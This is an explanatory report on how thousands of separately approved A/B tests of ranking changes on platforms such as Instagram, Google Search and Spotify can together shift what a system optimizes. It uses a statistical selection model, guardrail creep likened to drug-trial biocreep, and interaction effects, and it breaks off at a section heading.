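# How thousands of separately approved ranking experiments can change what a platform optimizes

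## How a platform tests and approves a ranking change

Social networks, search engines, shops and streaming services hold far more items than anyone can look at, so each runs a ranking system, software that decides which posts, pages or products a user sees and in what order. The companies change these systems all the time and rely heavily on experiments to choose the changes. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current system or a changed one and compares what the two groups do. If the changed version does well enough by the company's rules, the company launches it, releasing it to all or nearly all users.

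Each test measures the effect of one change. Suppose a platform launches 400 ranking changes in a year, and each has a file containing a proposal, a randomized comparison, a passing result and the name of the person who approved it. By December, the feed shows more video from strangers, fewer posts from friends and more arguments than it did in January, though nobody proposed that shift in any of the 400 files. The launches may have produced it together, or users and authors may have changed their habits, and the files alone aren't enough to tell which. Whether launches can add up this way, and why the result would be hard to trace to any one decision, depends a good deal on what a test compares and what an approval covers.

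### The ranking score

A ranking system orders items by a ranking score, one number for each item. The usual form, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), is a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities of various user responses, together with other signals such as the credibility of a source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the version that Meta uses on Instagram Feed. With some complications left out, the score of a post is

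score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is a prediction (the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the expected seconds of viewing) and each w is the weight that the platform gives it. The sum can be long. For Facebook's Feed, Meta reports more than 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals.

A hypothetical example with three terms shows how much a single weight can affect a ranking. A like has weight 1, a view of more than ten seconds has weight 0.2, and the example compares two posts as the weight on comments rises from 2 to 3.

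| Post | Chance of like | Chance of comment | Chance of long view | Score, comment weight 2 | Score, comment weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Parking dispute | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The order reverses once the comment weight passes 2.5, although the predictions have not changed and nobody has decided to give parking disputes more room. The engineer who raised the weight may have been thinking of quite different posts.

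Often software, rather than an engineer, chooses the weights. Meta tunes Instagram's weights against a few headline metrics by Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to choose the next settings to try. Chen and colleagues note that because the score is a formula and not a trained model, adding a term is a configuration change that ships in hours and can be withdrawn just as quickly.

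### From proposal to launch

One Instagram launch illustrates the stages. A viewer who likes a recommended post can tap "See more" to ask for others like it. Meta already predicted the probability p of that tap, and engineers proposed adding a weighted term to the ranking score, max(0, p − b), where b is the average p among the recommended posts competing for a place at that moment. A post with p = 0.004 against an average of 0.003 gets 0.001 times the weight added to its score, and a post below the average gets nothing extra.

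A product team usually proposes a ranking change, and another team sets the conditions for approval. In *Rewarding Noise*, a study of testing at Amazon, Kessler (2026) calls this second team the "experience owner", which is responsible for the whole of a page or service that customers see. On the Amazon service he studied, the owner wanted to raise one metric while protecting another, and several product teams tested features against those conditions.

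Google usually begins the A/B test with 0.1% of people, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. The two groups will differ by chance even if the change does nothing, so analysts report an estimate with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true effect in 95% of tests. In the Instagram tests that Chen and colleagues report, the range for sessions (separate visits to the app) extends about 0.020% either side of the estimate. A measured gain of 0.018% therefore has a range from just below zero to about 0.038%, and analysts cannot distinguish it from no effect, while a gain of 0.041% has a range entirely above zero. Differences this small still matter to a company with an audience as large as Instagram's.

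Deciding what should count as a gain is harder. Platforms care about outcomes such as how many people will still use the service daily in six months, which a test of a week or two cannot measure. Analysts instead use a proxy metric, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. At Instagram, Meta treats sessions as the best available proxy for daily active users and as hard to inflate merely by reordering posts. Some companies combine several proxies into an overall evaluation criterion, a single metric by which they judge every test. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) caution in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a good criterion takes long research and wide agreement inside the company, and that one criterion may not be enough for a company with several lines of business.

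Spotify uses a written decision rule with several kinds of metric. At least one success metric must improve by a statistically significant amount. Guardrail metrics, which the change is not supposed to improve, must not worsen by more than a set margin. In one example, a team tries to raise minutes of music played and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The rule also includes checks that none of these metrics has clearly deteriorated, that crashes have not clearly increased, and that the random split of users worked.

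The guardrail is supposed to stop unwanted change, but it can let small losses through. Suppose the margin is a 0.5% fall in podcast minutes, and the test gives an estimate of −0.1% with a range from −0.25% to +0.05%. The change passes because the whole range lies above −0.5%, and since the range includes zero, there is no clear deterioration. Yet the best single guess is that people will spend slightly less time listening to podcasts. This rule is reasonable for one decision, because no finite test can exclude every small loss. After the launch, however, the next test compares against the new system, which already includes any small loss from this change.

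In the last step, people review the change. At Google, engineers and search analysts go through the data with legal and privacy experts before they approve a launch. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a paper from a workshop of 26 specialists, that launch decisions often also depend on judgments about benefits and drawbacks that the metrics miss.

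Meta approved the "See more" term even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%, because it also raised a measure of interest in recommended posts by 0.63%. The same team's other launches were approved on other grounds. Chen and colleagues state that the launch bar "is not uniform"; reviewers judge a term on the metric it was built to move. The six launches they studied, all of them live, are shown below.

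| What the new term rewards | Result behind the approval |
|---|---|
| Posts likely to hold attention longer than most others of their format and size | Feed time spent +0.447% |
| Posts likely to hold attention longer than they do on average (main part of the feed) | Impressions +0.665% |
| Recommended posts likely to draw a "See more" tap | Interest in recommended posts +0.63% |
| Posts likely to hold attention longer than they do on average (top of the feed) | Sessions +0.066% |
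| Posts more likely than most candidates to get a view of over ten seconds | Sessions +0.034% (for a bundle of changes) |
| Posts that a viewer is likely to share outside Instagram, relative to that viewer's habits | Sessions +0.030% (for a bundle of changes) |

The six approvals rest on four different metrics. Each can be sensible, and every term also had to pass Meta's wider panel of metrics and guardrails, but the six files contain no single stated objective that all six launches served. Airbnb's search team used a more uniform standard. *JourneyFormer* (2026) reports that each new input to the team's previous ranking model had to increase bookings or booked nights in an A/B test, and that several hundred inputs were added this way over the years. Using the same standard makes the approvals easier to compare, but it doesn't test the combined effect of all those inputs.

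### Tests that share the same users

A company could keep its tests separate by giving each one its own users, but it would soon run out of users. Meta studied its six terms with four groups, each with 3% of traffic. A test of that design takes up 12% of traffic, so only eight could run at once.

Platforms avoid this problem by sorting tests into layers. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that every user can be in one test from each layer at once, and that the platform randomly assigns users separately in each layer. Someone in the changed group of a ranking test is then no more likely than anyone else to be in the changed group of a notification test. If half of all users see the new notifications, about half of each ranking group does too, so the comparison between the two ranking groups stays fair. Tests that would break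 the product if one user were in both can go in the same layer, where they have separate users. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) calls such cases collisions and distinguishes them from interactions, where both changes work but the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

Fresh random draws average over interactions rather than removing them. The ranking test in the example measures the effect of the ranking change when half of the users have the new notifications. If both changes launch, everybody will have the notifications, so the effect of the ranking change can differ from the one measured. The difference may well be negligible for two unrelated changes. With many tests, checking every combination by brute force becomes impossible, since each user is either in or out of each test. *Statistical Properties of Exclusive and Non-exclusive Online Randomized Experiments using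 Bucket Reuse* (2020) puts the number of possible paths at 2 to the power of the number of tests. Ten tests give 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million.

### How many tests, and how many launches

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. Both figures come from Sigerson and colleagues, whose workshop brought together people from 15 platforms and four universities. They also cite published counts of more than 25,000 tests a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and hundreds of thousands at Meta. They quote an earlier survey of 13 organisations, which found that most tests ran for two weeks or less.

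These totals cover much more than ranking. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) reports that engineers there run every change as an experiment, including bug fixes and redesigns. Most of the workshop paper concerns how well a short test of a single change predicts its long-run effect. It explicitly excludes methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes, such as everything done to a recommender in six months. Platforms may still measure that combined effect, but this paper, the best recent account of industry practice, does not cover whether they do.

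Platforms do not launch every change they test. Google gives the clearest public figures, the latest of which are for 2023, when it ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic and made 4,781 launches in Search, about 13 a day. Its headline figure of over 700,000 experiments consists mainly of quality tests, in which paid raters judge search results, so it is a poor guide to the number of A/B tests. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) reports more than 17,000 live experiments and about 3,600 launches for 2019. The ratios of launches to live experiments, 28% for 2023 and 21% for 2019, are not exactly success rates, because one launch can need several experiments and Google does not say how many launches went through a live test. The number of launches matters more for combined effects, since a rejected change leaves the system as it was.

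### What can drift, and what counts as drift

Saying that a platform "now optimizes something else" can mean a change in its written metric, in the weights and models used to optimize that metric, or in the resulting behaviour.

Changes to the written metric are the easiest to trace. When the experience owner in Kessler's study changed the launch criteria in 2024, the new criteria were announced in May and enforced through the testing software from September. Anyone in the company could tell when the criteria had changed and who was responsible.

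Weights and models can change while the metric stays the same, and a weight's effect can change without anyone editing it. Pinterest used to rank related pins by taking the main ranker's score and adding a bonus for past engagement, multiplied by a hand-set weight. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how a new ranker could disrupt this balance by producing larger scores overall. If it doubled every score, the bonus would count for half as much relative to the rest, even with the same weight. Pinterest's engineers noticed the problem and began to retrain the parts together. At Instagram, Meta approved the time-spent term at the top of the feed for launch based on a replicated 0.066% gain in sessions. Eight weeks of retuning later, Chen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.009%, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the term still raised feed time spent by 0.218%. They attributed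 the loss to changes in the surrounding formula, which is plausible, but no separate experiment confirmed it.

Behaviour, the mix of items that people see, can differ most from what any document describes. The impressions term in the table left sessions flat but raised impressions outside the video viewer by 2.21%, as people saw more photos and shorter items. Meta's reviewers knew about this shift and approved the term because of it. If a shift of the same size had been spread over thirty launches, and none had listed it as a result, no one would have reviewed it.

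This report calls that last kind of case aggregate drift, meaning a change in a system's behaviour or effective objective that results from many launches and was not the aim of any of them. The effective objective is the trade-off the system makes in practice, even if it differs from the written metric. A deliberate change of goal is not aggregate drift, even if its consequences surprise everyone. When Facebook adopted a point system that valued comments above likes, for example, people proposed and approved the change, and critics could argue with them about it. A bad side effect of a single launch doesn't count either, because one test can in principle find it and one reversal can undo it. Nor does a steady rise in sessions, if each launch was meant to raise sessions a little. But a by-product that grew along with the sessions, such as a feed with fewer posts from friends, would count if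 the launches caused it and it was not the goal of any proposal.

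## Theory: how changes that each pass can add up to an unplanned one

Approved changes can add up to drift even when reviewers are careful and tests are well run. A platform that keeps launching whatever raises one metric will also move anything that tends to rise or fall with that metric, including qualities nobody tested. A small statistical model shows how large this side effect can be and what it depends on.

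### The model

Suppose a platform has many candidate changes. Each has a true effect m on the metric that decides whether it launches, such as sessions, and a true effect q on a quality that the test leaves out, such as how many posts from friends people see. A true effect is what the platform would measure with an unlimited number of users. Across the candidates, m and q each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, so a candidate is as likely to lower each quantity as to raise it. Their standard deviations, sd(m) and sd(q), give the typical size of an effect. The correlation between m and q, r, lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative if the candidates that raise sessions tend to reduce posts from friends.

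The test adds noise, so the measured effect is m plus an error with standard deviation s. The platform launches a change if its measured effect exceeds 1.96s, that is, if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero.

These assumptions are standard. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, uses them to study experiments at Netflix, and calls normal effects with mean zero "a workhorse model in the literature". His purpose is the reverse of this section's, since he wants proxy metrics whose gains bring gains in a "north star", the outcome the company really cares about, such as whether subscribers stay. In his simulations the correlation runs from 0 to 1, but the algebra also holds when it is negative.

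The average q among launched changes follows in three steps.

Measured effects vary for two reasons, real differences between candidates and noise, so their standard deviation is √(sd(m)² + s²). In these units the launch threshold is

k = 1.96s / √(sd(m)² + s²)

For a normal distribution, the average measured effect among the changes that pass is √(sd(m)² + s²) × λ(k), where λ(k) = φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)). Here φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and 1 − Φ(k) is the share of the area under the curve beyond k, which is also the share of candidates the platform launches.

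The last step goes from the measured effect to q. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line. Its slope here is r × sd(q) × sd(m)/(sd(m)² + s²). The noise makes the slope flatter, since part of any measured gain is luck and luck carries no information about q. Multiplying the slope by the average measured effect gives

mean of q among launches = r × sd(q) × sd(m)/√(sd(m)² + s²) × λ(k)

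Chou's formula for the expected return on the north star, divided by the probability of a launch, reduces to the same expression when the company puts all its weight on the proxy. Every factor except r is positive, so the sign of r alone determines whether the launches improve or damage the untested quality, regardless of what the engineers intended.

### A year of 2,000 tests

Suppose the platform runs 2,000 tests in a year, sd(m), sd(q) and s are all 0.05%, and r is −0.2. This correlation is so weak that a candidate's exact effect on sessions would explain only 4% of the variation in its effect on posts from friends, and an engineer looking over a dozen candidates would probably see no pattern.

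The standard deviation of measured effects is then about 0.071%, and k is 1.386. About 8.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the platform launches about 166 of the 2,000 changes. λ(k) is 1.84, and the formulas give these averages and sums:

| | Average launch | Sum over 166 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain in the tested metric | +0.130% | +21.6% |
| True gain in the tested metric | +0.065% | +10.8% |
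| True change in the untested quality | −0.013% | −2.2% |

The reviewers in this example do their job well. Only about 7 of the 166 launches really lower the tested metric, and together the launches raise it by more than a tenth. But the gains recorded in their files total twice that. This overstatement is called the winner's curse, and it arises when a company selects changes because their measured results were high. Real improvement and lucky noise both raise a measured result, so the changes that pass tend to have both. Because real differences and noise have the same standard deviation in this example, half of the average measured gain is luck.

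Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, shows that for a change with a fixed true effect m and a launch bar c, the expected overstatement among launches is s × λ((c − m)/s). With the numbers above, c is 0.098%. A change with a true effect of 0.05% that clears this bar will show a gain of 0.125% on average, two and a half times its true effect. For a change with a true effect of 0.2%, which would pass nearly every time, the overstatement is only about 0.003%. The curse is therefore worst in tests with low power, which usually miss a real effect of the size in question. Applied to Amazon's 2023 launches, Kessler's correction leaves 41% of the summed estimates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that people also use "winner's curse" for the gap between a winner's estimate and the true value of the best option available. The table above instead compares the measured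 gains of the launched changes with their own true gains.

The winner's curse and the drift both come from selection, but they are separate problems. A company can correct its estimate of the gain in sessions from 21.6% to 10.8% without learning what happened to posts from friends.

The 2.2% fall in the untested quality is an average over many imaginary years. In any one year with 166 launches, chance would move the result by a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so a fall between 1% and 3.5% would not be unusual. Whether a fall of this size matters depends on the quality. A reader would hardly notice a feed with 2% fewer posts from friends, but five such years would remove about 10%.

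About 100 of the 166 launches lower the quality, by 4.5% in all, and the other 66 raise it, by 2.3%. An engineer defending the launch process could point to dozens of approved changes that brought more posts from friends. Even the most harmful launch of the year would typically lower the quality by only about 0.15%, so reversing it would leave more than nine-tenths of the net fall in place.

### Better tests of the same metric

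It is tempting to blame the noise for all this and to ask for larger tests or a stricter bar. The model gives little support for that. Here is the same year with different tests, still with r at −0.2:

| Version of the example | Launches | True gain in tested metric | Change in untested quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 166 | +10.8% | −2.2% |
| Stricter bar (2.58s) | 68 | +5.3% | −1.1% |
| Half the noise | 381 | +24.3% | −4.9% |
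| No noise | 1,000 | +39.9% | −8.0% |

In every row, quality falls by a fifth of what the metric gains. This ratio is r × sd(q)/sd(m), so it doesn't depend on the noise or the bar. A stricter bar therefore reduces the loss in quality only by reducing the metric's gain in the same proportion. With more precise tests, the platform finds more of the changes that raise the metric, and so loses more quality. A platform that could measure sessions perfectly would have the largest drift.

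A stricter bar may even make the choice of metric worse. Chou finds that when only extreme results lead to launches, the best rule for the company puts more weight on metrics with little statistical noise. He warns that such metrics are often less closely aligned with the outcome the company cares about. In the terms used here, the company would exchange a metric with a favourable r for one that is easier to move.

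The drift therefore comes from applying the launch rule 2,000 times, and a reviewer who inspects only one of those decisions will learn little about it. Some companies do evaluate launch rules across many experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a method that Netflix used to compare rules by their cumulative returns over a collection of past tests. On a sample of those tests, a new rule would have raised cumulative returns by about 33%. The same method could show how a rule affects other qualities, if the company had measured them.

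### Why the individual files show nothing

Suppose the company does measure posts from friends in every test, with the same noise of 0.05%, and flags a change when a one-sided test at the 5% level indicates harm. It then flags a change only if the measured fall exceeds 0.082%. The average launch has a true effect of −0.013%, about a quarter of one standard deviation of the noise, and has about an 8% chance of being flagged. A change with no effect on these posts has a 5% chance, so a flag is very weak evidence of harm of this size.

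Larger tests could find a fall of 0.013%. To detect it four times out of five, the company would need to reduce noise to about 0.005%. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so the test would need about 91 times as many people. No platform has room for 2,000 tests of that size in a year. Chou reports that the vast majority of changes to a subscription service, including changes to its recommendations, have effects on retention so small that only very large experiments can detect them. Sigerson and colleagues give a figure of 10,000 or more tests a year on a large platform, which suggests that little traffic is left for experiments of that size.

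The combined harm would be obvious if the platform could run one test of the January system against the December system. With the same noise of 0.05%, the fall of 2.2% would be more than 40 times the noise. In principle the platform can detect the harm this way, but only if someone makes that comparison.

An easier approach is to add up the estimates of q from the 166 files, but this works only if the error in the measured quality is unrelated to the error in the measured metric. In that case, the errors would partly cancel, leaving a total of about −2.2% with noise of about 0.64 percentage points. That is more than three standard deviations from zero and would justify an alarm. However, there is good reason to doubt that the errors are unrelated, because they come from the same people. If chance puts a few more heavy users into the changed group, that group will record more sessions and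 also see more posts from friends. When the company selects changes with lucky results on sessions, it therefore also selects lucky results on posts from friends.

This distortion can be large enough to make a loss look like a gain. In the simulations that Chou designed to be realistic, the errors in the two metrics have a correlation of 0.4. With that correlation in our example, an analyst who added up all 166 files would find a total gain of 2.2% in posts from friends, or an average of 0.013% per file, in a year when those posts actually fell by 2.2%.

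The same problem affects any attempt to estimate r from past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* distinguishes the covariance of true effects from the covariance of estimated effects, which includes spurious correlation from finite samples. Chou's procedure therefore estimates the covariance of the noise from user data within each test and keeps it separate from the covariance of the true effects. A scatter plot of measured changes in two metrics mixes true effects with noise, and when the effects are small it may show mostly noise.

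### Losses that the rules permit

The calculation so far concerned a quality that the launch rule leaves out. Losses can also add up in guardrail metrics, where the company measures each loss and accepts it. In the Spotify example above, a change passed with an estimated 0.1% fall in podcast minutes because the margin allowed a fall of up to 0.5%. If 166 launches in a row each actually reduced podcast minutes by 0.1%, the total would fall to 0.999¹⁶⁶, or 84.7%, of its starting level. That is a loss of about 15%, thirty times the margin, even though each launch stayed well within it. If each launch reduced podcast minutes by the full 0.5%, the service would lose more than half of them.

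This loss can accumulate because each launch resets the baseline, and no term in the rule refers to the system of a year ago.

Medical statisticians know the problem from drug trials. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the established one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers may accept a slightly worse drug because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. They calculate a confidence interval for the old drug's advantage, and the new drug passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. Spotify's test of a guardrail metric has the same form.

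D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, use the term "biocreep" for what can happen over a series of such trials. A slightly inferior drug passes and becomes the comparator for the next generation, from which a slightly worse drug passes, and so on until the comparator is no better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four consecutive trials, each comparing a new treatment only with the one before. The treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. The closest medical parallel to software versions may be in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials that raises concerns about stents and heart valves whose makers test each generation only against the previous one.

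D'Agostino and colleagues consider biocreep a real possibility but "easy to address" by always comparing a new treatment with the best existing one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on drugs that prevent migraine, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the original trials in which the reference drug beat a placebo. Both remedies replace the moving baseline with a fixed one. A platform can do something similar by keeping a group of users, known as a holdout, on an older version, though an old ranking system becomes outdated in a way that an old drug does not. D'Agostino and colleagues raise a related concern in medicine, that an advantage over placebo measured years ago may no longer hold once medical practice has changed. They say this doubt sometimes ends the discussion of a margin altogether.

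Another response is to narrow the margin, which requires more participants. For an infection that both drugs cure in 70% of cases, D'Agostino and colleagues estimate that a trial needs about 400 patients with a margin of 15 percentage points and about 900 with a margin of 10. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. By the same rule, a platform cutting its margin from 0.5% to 0.1% would need about 25 times as many users in each test.

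Published medical trials suggest that little of the permitted loss occurs in practice. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) pooled 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The pooled ratio was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010), where a ratio above 1 would have meant that the new treatments did worse. The typical margin would have allowed a ratio of 1.31, so on average almost none of the permitted loss occurred. Soonawala and colleagues add that unpublished trials may have had worse results and that they could not rule out biased reporting. Their study also compared each new treatment only with the standard one in its own trial, so it did not measure losses across a chain of successive standards.

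Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, reach a less comfortable conclusion. They used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate which treatments would pass under various assumptions about the candidates. If half of the candidates are worse than the standard, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. If 69% of the candidates are worse, so are 52% of those that pass. The margin screens out some bad treatments, but it can't make up for a poor set of candidates. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Gladstone and Vach assumed the mix of good and bad candidates, while Soonawala and colleagues measured results. Together they suggest that the margin limits the loss and that the quality of the candidates determines how close the total comes to that limit.

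For a ranking system, then, the rules permit the 15% loss, but it is not a forecast. In the model above, where effects have a standard deviation of 0.05%, only about one candidate in forty would cause a loss of 0.1% or more, so 166 such launches in a row could not happen by accident. They could happen if the platform had a reason to favour them, for example if music minutes rose mainly by displacing podcast minutes. The rule would then let the displacement continue as long as each step was small.

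### When the argument fails

With r equal to 0, the launches are a random sample with respect to the untested quality. Good and bad effects largely cancel, and the expected change is zero. The total still varies, since 166 random effects of 0.05% rarely add up to exactly zero, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of launches. In the example it is 0.64 percentage points. Four times as many launches would double it to 1.3 points, whereas the average fall with r at −0.2 would quadruple to 8.6%. That average fall exceeds the standard deviation after about 15 launches, so r hardly matters for a team that makes five launches a year but matters a great deal for a platform with thousands.

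When many qualities are considered together, the effects of launches will not cancel out for all of them. Among 100 unrelated qualities with r = 0, about five would move by more than 1.3% in a year of 166 launches by chance alone. An outside critic who searched for the most changed aspect of a feed would find one of these five. The change would be real and would count as aggregate drift as defined here, but it would not be evidence that the tested metric was at fault, and it might well reverse the next year.

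If r is positive, the untested quality improves even though no one planned it, rising by 2.2% when r is +0.2. There are good reasons to expect a positive r for some qualities. A change that makes pages load faster probably helps everything, and companies try to pick proxy metrics that rise along with what they value, which is the purpose of Chou's method. But there are also reasons to expect a negative r. A feed has a limited number of places near the top, so a video from a stranger that takes one displaces something else. A mature platform may also have used up most of the changes that improve everything, leaving ones that trade one good for another. The sign of r can differ between qualities and may change as the platform matures.

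A guardrail on the quality itself can help a great deal if the company measures the quality and enforces the rule. Suppose that the platform in the example refuses every launch that its 5% test flags as harmful to posts from friends, and that the errors in the two metrics are unrelated. It then launches 139 changes instead of 166. The true gain in the tested metric drops from 10.8% to 8.9%, but the fall in posts from friends shrinks from 2.2% to 0.4%. The test catches a harm of average size only 8% of the time, but harm varies widely between launches, and the 27 rejected changes are on average about five times as harmful as the typical launch. Rejecting them offsets most of the small losses that the company can't detect.

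The guardrail helps less if the errors in the two metrics have Chou's correlation of 0.4. Harmful changes with lucky results then pass more often, and it still leaves a fall of 1.0%. If the company checks only that the loss stays within a margin of 0.5%, almost every candidate in the example passes, because the margin is many times larger than any likely effect of a candidate. A guardrail also cannot protect a quality that the company has not thought to measure.

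Changing some of the model's other assumptions could raise or lower the estimate. In the model, candidates leave the untested quality unchanged on average. If the typical candidate instead lowers it by 0.01%, perhaps because each adds a little clutter to the screen, then 166 launches lower it by 1.7% even if r is 0. The model also uses one unchanging distribution for all candidates. Goetz-Weiss and Cai, in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, a guide from the software company Datadog, note that this assumption fails when a company moves from small tweaks to large redesigns. Extreme effects may also be more common than in a normal distribution; Chou checked this by simulation and found that his main results held. The sums in the example treat effects as additive and permanent. If launches strengthen or weaken one another, or if users respond differently after six months,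 the total could be larger or smaller than 2.2%, or have the opposite sign.

### Kahn's railway and the missing decision

In a 1966 essay, the economist Alfred Kahn used the term "tyranny of small decisions" for outcomes like this, which no one chose. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, whose story Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train was the only service that ran in all weathers, but it was slow, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost money and closed in 1959, which dismayed the travellers who had chosen other transport. Kahn's point was that a hundred people who each choose a small option x have not voted for the large result X, even if X is simply a hundred times x, because nobody asked them about X. The 166 launch reviews have the same gap. Reviewers decide whether each change is worth making, but no review covers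 whether the platform should give up 2% of its posts from friends for 11% more sessions. Some people might well accept that trade. The comparison is limited because Ithaca's travellers were strangers with no means of deciding together, whereas one company controls all of a platform's launches and could consider the overall trade at any time.

### What the evidence has to supply

The model shows that a large unplanned change can occur even when the tests are sound and the approvals are honest. Whether this has happened on real platforms depends on their actual numbers, which can't be derived from the model. The example uses round numbers to make it easy to follow. Instagram's tests are about five times as precise as the example assumes, and Google launches a much larger share of what it tests than the example's 8%.

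The most important unknown is r, the correlation between true effects on the metrics that decide launches and true effects on the qualities that people later complain about. To estimate r, a company needs to measure both kinds of effect across many tests and remove the noise they share. The spread of effects on the untested quality, sd(q), is nearly as important, because the drift grows in direct proportion to it. The number of launches is better known than either, at least at Google, although the count includes many launches unrelated to ranking.

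Whether the effects can be added at all also depends on how much the launched changes interact, and on how the effect in a two-week test relates to the effect a year later. Measuring the combined effect directly would make most of these estimates unnecessary, because the measurement would include the interactions and the slow responses, whatever the value of r. It would not show which of the 166 launches had caused the change.

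## Experiments on combinations of changes

The total for the year of 166 launches is a simple sum, which assumes that each change has the same effect whatever else the platform has launched. That assumption is wrong for some pairs of changes. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (August 2023) gives the example of an advertisement whose text turns red in one test and whose background turns red in another. Either change might pass alone, but users who get both can't read the advertisement.

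An interaction effect is the difference between the effect of two changes together and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that changes A and B each raise sessions by 0.2% alone, but that the two together lower sessions by 0.1%:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | +0.2% |
| With A | +0.2% | −0.1% |

The separate effects add up to +0.4%, but the combined effect is −0.1%, so the interaction effect is −0.5 percentage points. A has an effect of +0.2% on users who don't have B and −0.3% on users who do.

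Vermeer (2023), in *interaction effects in online experimentation*, compounds the effects of two changes instead of adding them, so gains of 5% and 10% should give 15.5% together. For two gains of 0.2%, the methods differ by only 0.0004 percentage points, so addition is good enough. He also notes that the interaction between two tests can differ from one metric to another. Two ranking changes might have additive effects on sessions but together push posts from friends off the first screen, which an analyst who checked only sessions would miss.

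### How the division of users decides the result

A test of A averages over users who have B and users who don't. If a share p of users have B, the measured effect of A is

0.2% − 0.5% × p

which falls to zero when p reaches 40%. The test of B works the same way. Whether A and B launch therefore depends on how the company divides its users, as the table below shows. It assumes very precise tests and a company that launches every change with a positive result.

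| Traffic design | Measured effect of A | Measured effect of B | What launches | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate users for each test | +0.2% | +0.2% | Both | −0.1% |
| Each change goes to a random 1% of users | +0.195% | +0.195% | Both | −0.1% |
| Each change goes to a random half of users | −0.05% | −0.05% | Neither | 0 |
| A launches first, then B is on test | +0.2% | −0.3% | A only | +0.2% |

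When each change is tested on a small slice of users, hardly anyone has both changes. Each file correctly describes a system without the other change, but that system no longer exists once both launch. When each change is tested on half of users, the company avoids the loss from launching both but also gives up the 0.2% it could have gained from either change alone. Testing one change after the other finds the best outcome here, though the second team has to wait.

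When each change is tested on half of the users, the two measured effects, −0.05% and −0.05%, add up to exactly the joint effect of −0.1%, because each includes half of the interaction. The same holds for any number of changes, as long as they interact only in pairs. When each change is tested on a small slice of users, the measured effects leave out almost all of the interaction. Google usually starts a test with 0.1% of people, and Meta's groups on Instagram had 3% each, so their results for changes tested at the same time are closer to the small-slice case.

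### Why interactions are hard to detect

To look for an interaction, a platform can compare all four cells of the two-by-two table. Suppose it divides N users equally among them, and the metric varies between users with a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of A, which statisticians call a main effect, compares the half of users who have A with the half who don't. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

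√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction effect is the result with both changes plus the result with neither, minus the two results with one change each. Chance errors from all four cells enter the calculation, and each cell has only N/4 users:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When two changes each go independently to a random half of users, the standard error of their interaction is twice that of either change's main effect. Since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, detecting an interaction takes four times as many users as detecting a main effect of the same size. If each change goes to a random share p of users instead, the multiple is 1/(p(1 − p)). That is about 34 for shares of 3% and about 1,000 for shares of 0.1%, where one user in a million has both changes.

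In the earlier model, a test measured a main effect with a standard error of 0.05%. An equal two-by-two design would measure the interaction with a standard error of 0.10%, so the −0.5% in the worked example would be easy to detect. But a typical change in that model had an effect of only 0.05%, and an interaction of that size would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

Small interactions could still matter because there are so many pairs. The 166 launches form 166 × 165/2 = 13,695 pairs. If the interactions are positive as often as negative, with a standard deviation of 0.001%, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.12%. If they average −0.001%, their sum is −13.7%, which is larger in size than the year's true gain of 10.8% on the tested metric. A test of a single pair could not detect a 0.001% interaction, which is a hundredth of the test's standard error.

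Tiny interactions between changes matter in total only if they tend to have the same sign. There is some reason to expect negative interactions when many changes are meant to raise the same metric, since people have limited time and a feed has few places near the top. Changes can also reinforce each other, for example when one brings in new authors and another helps readers find them.

### What Microsoft found

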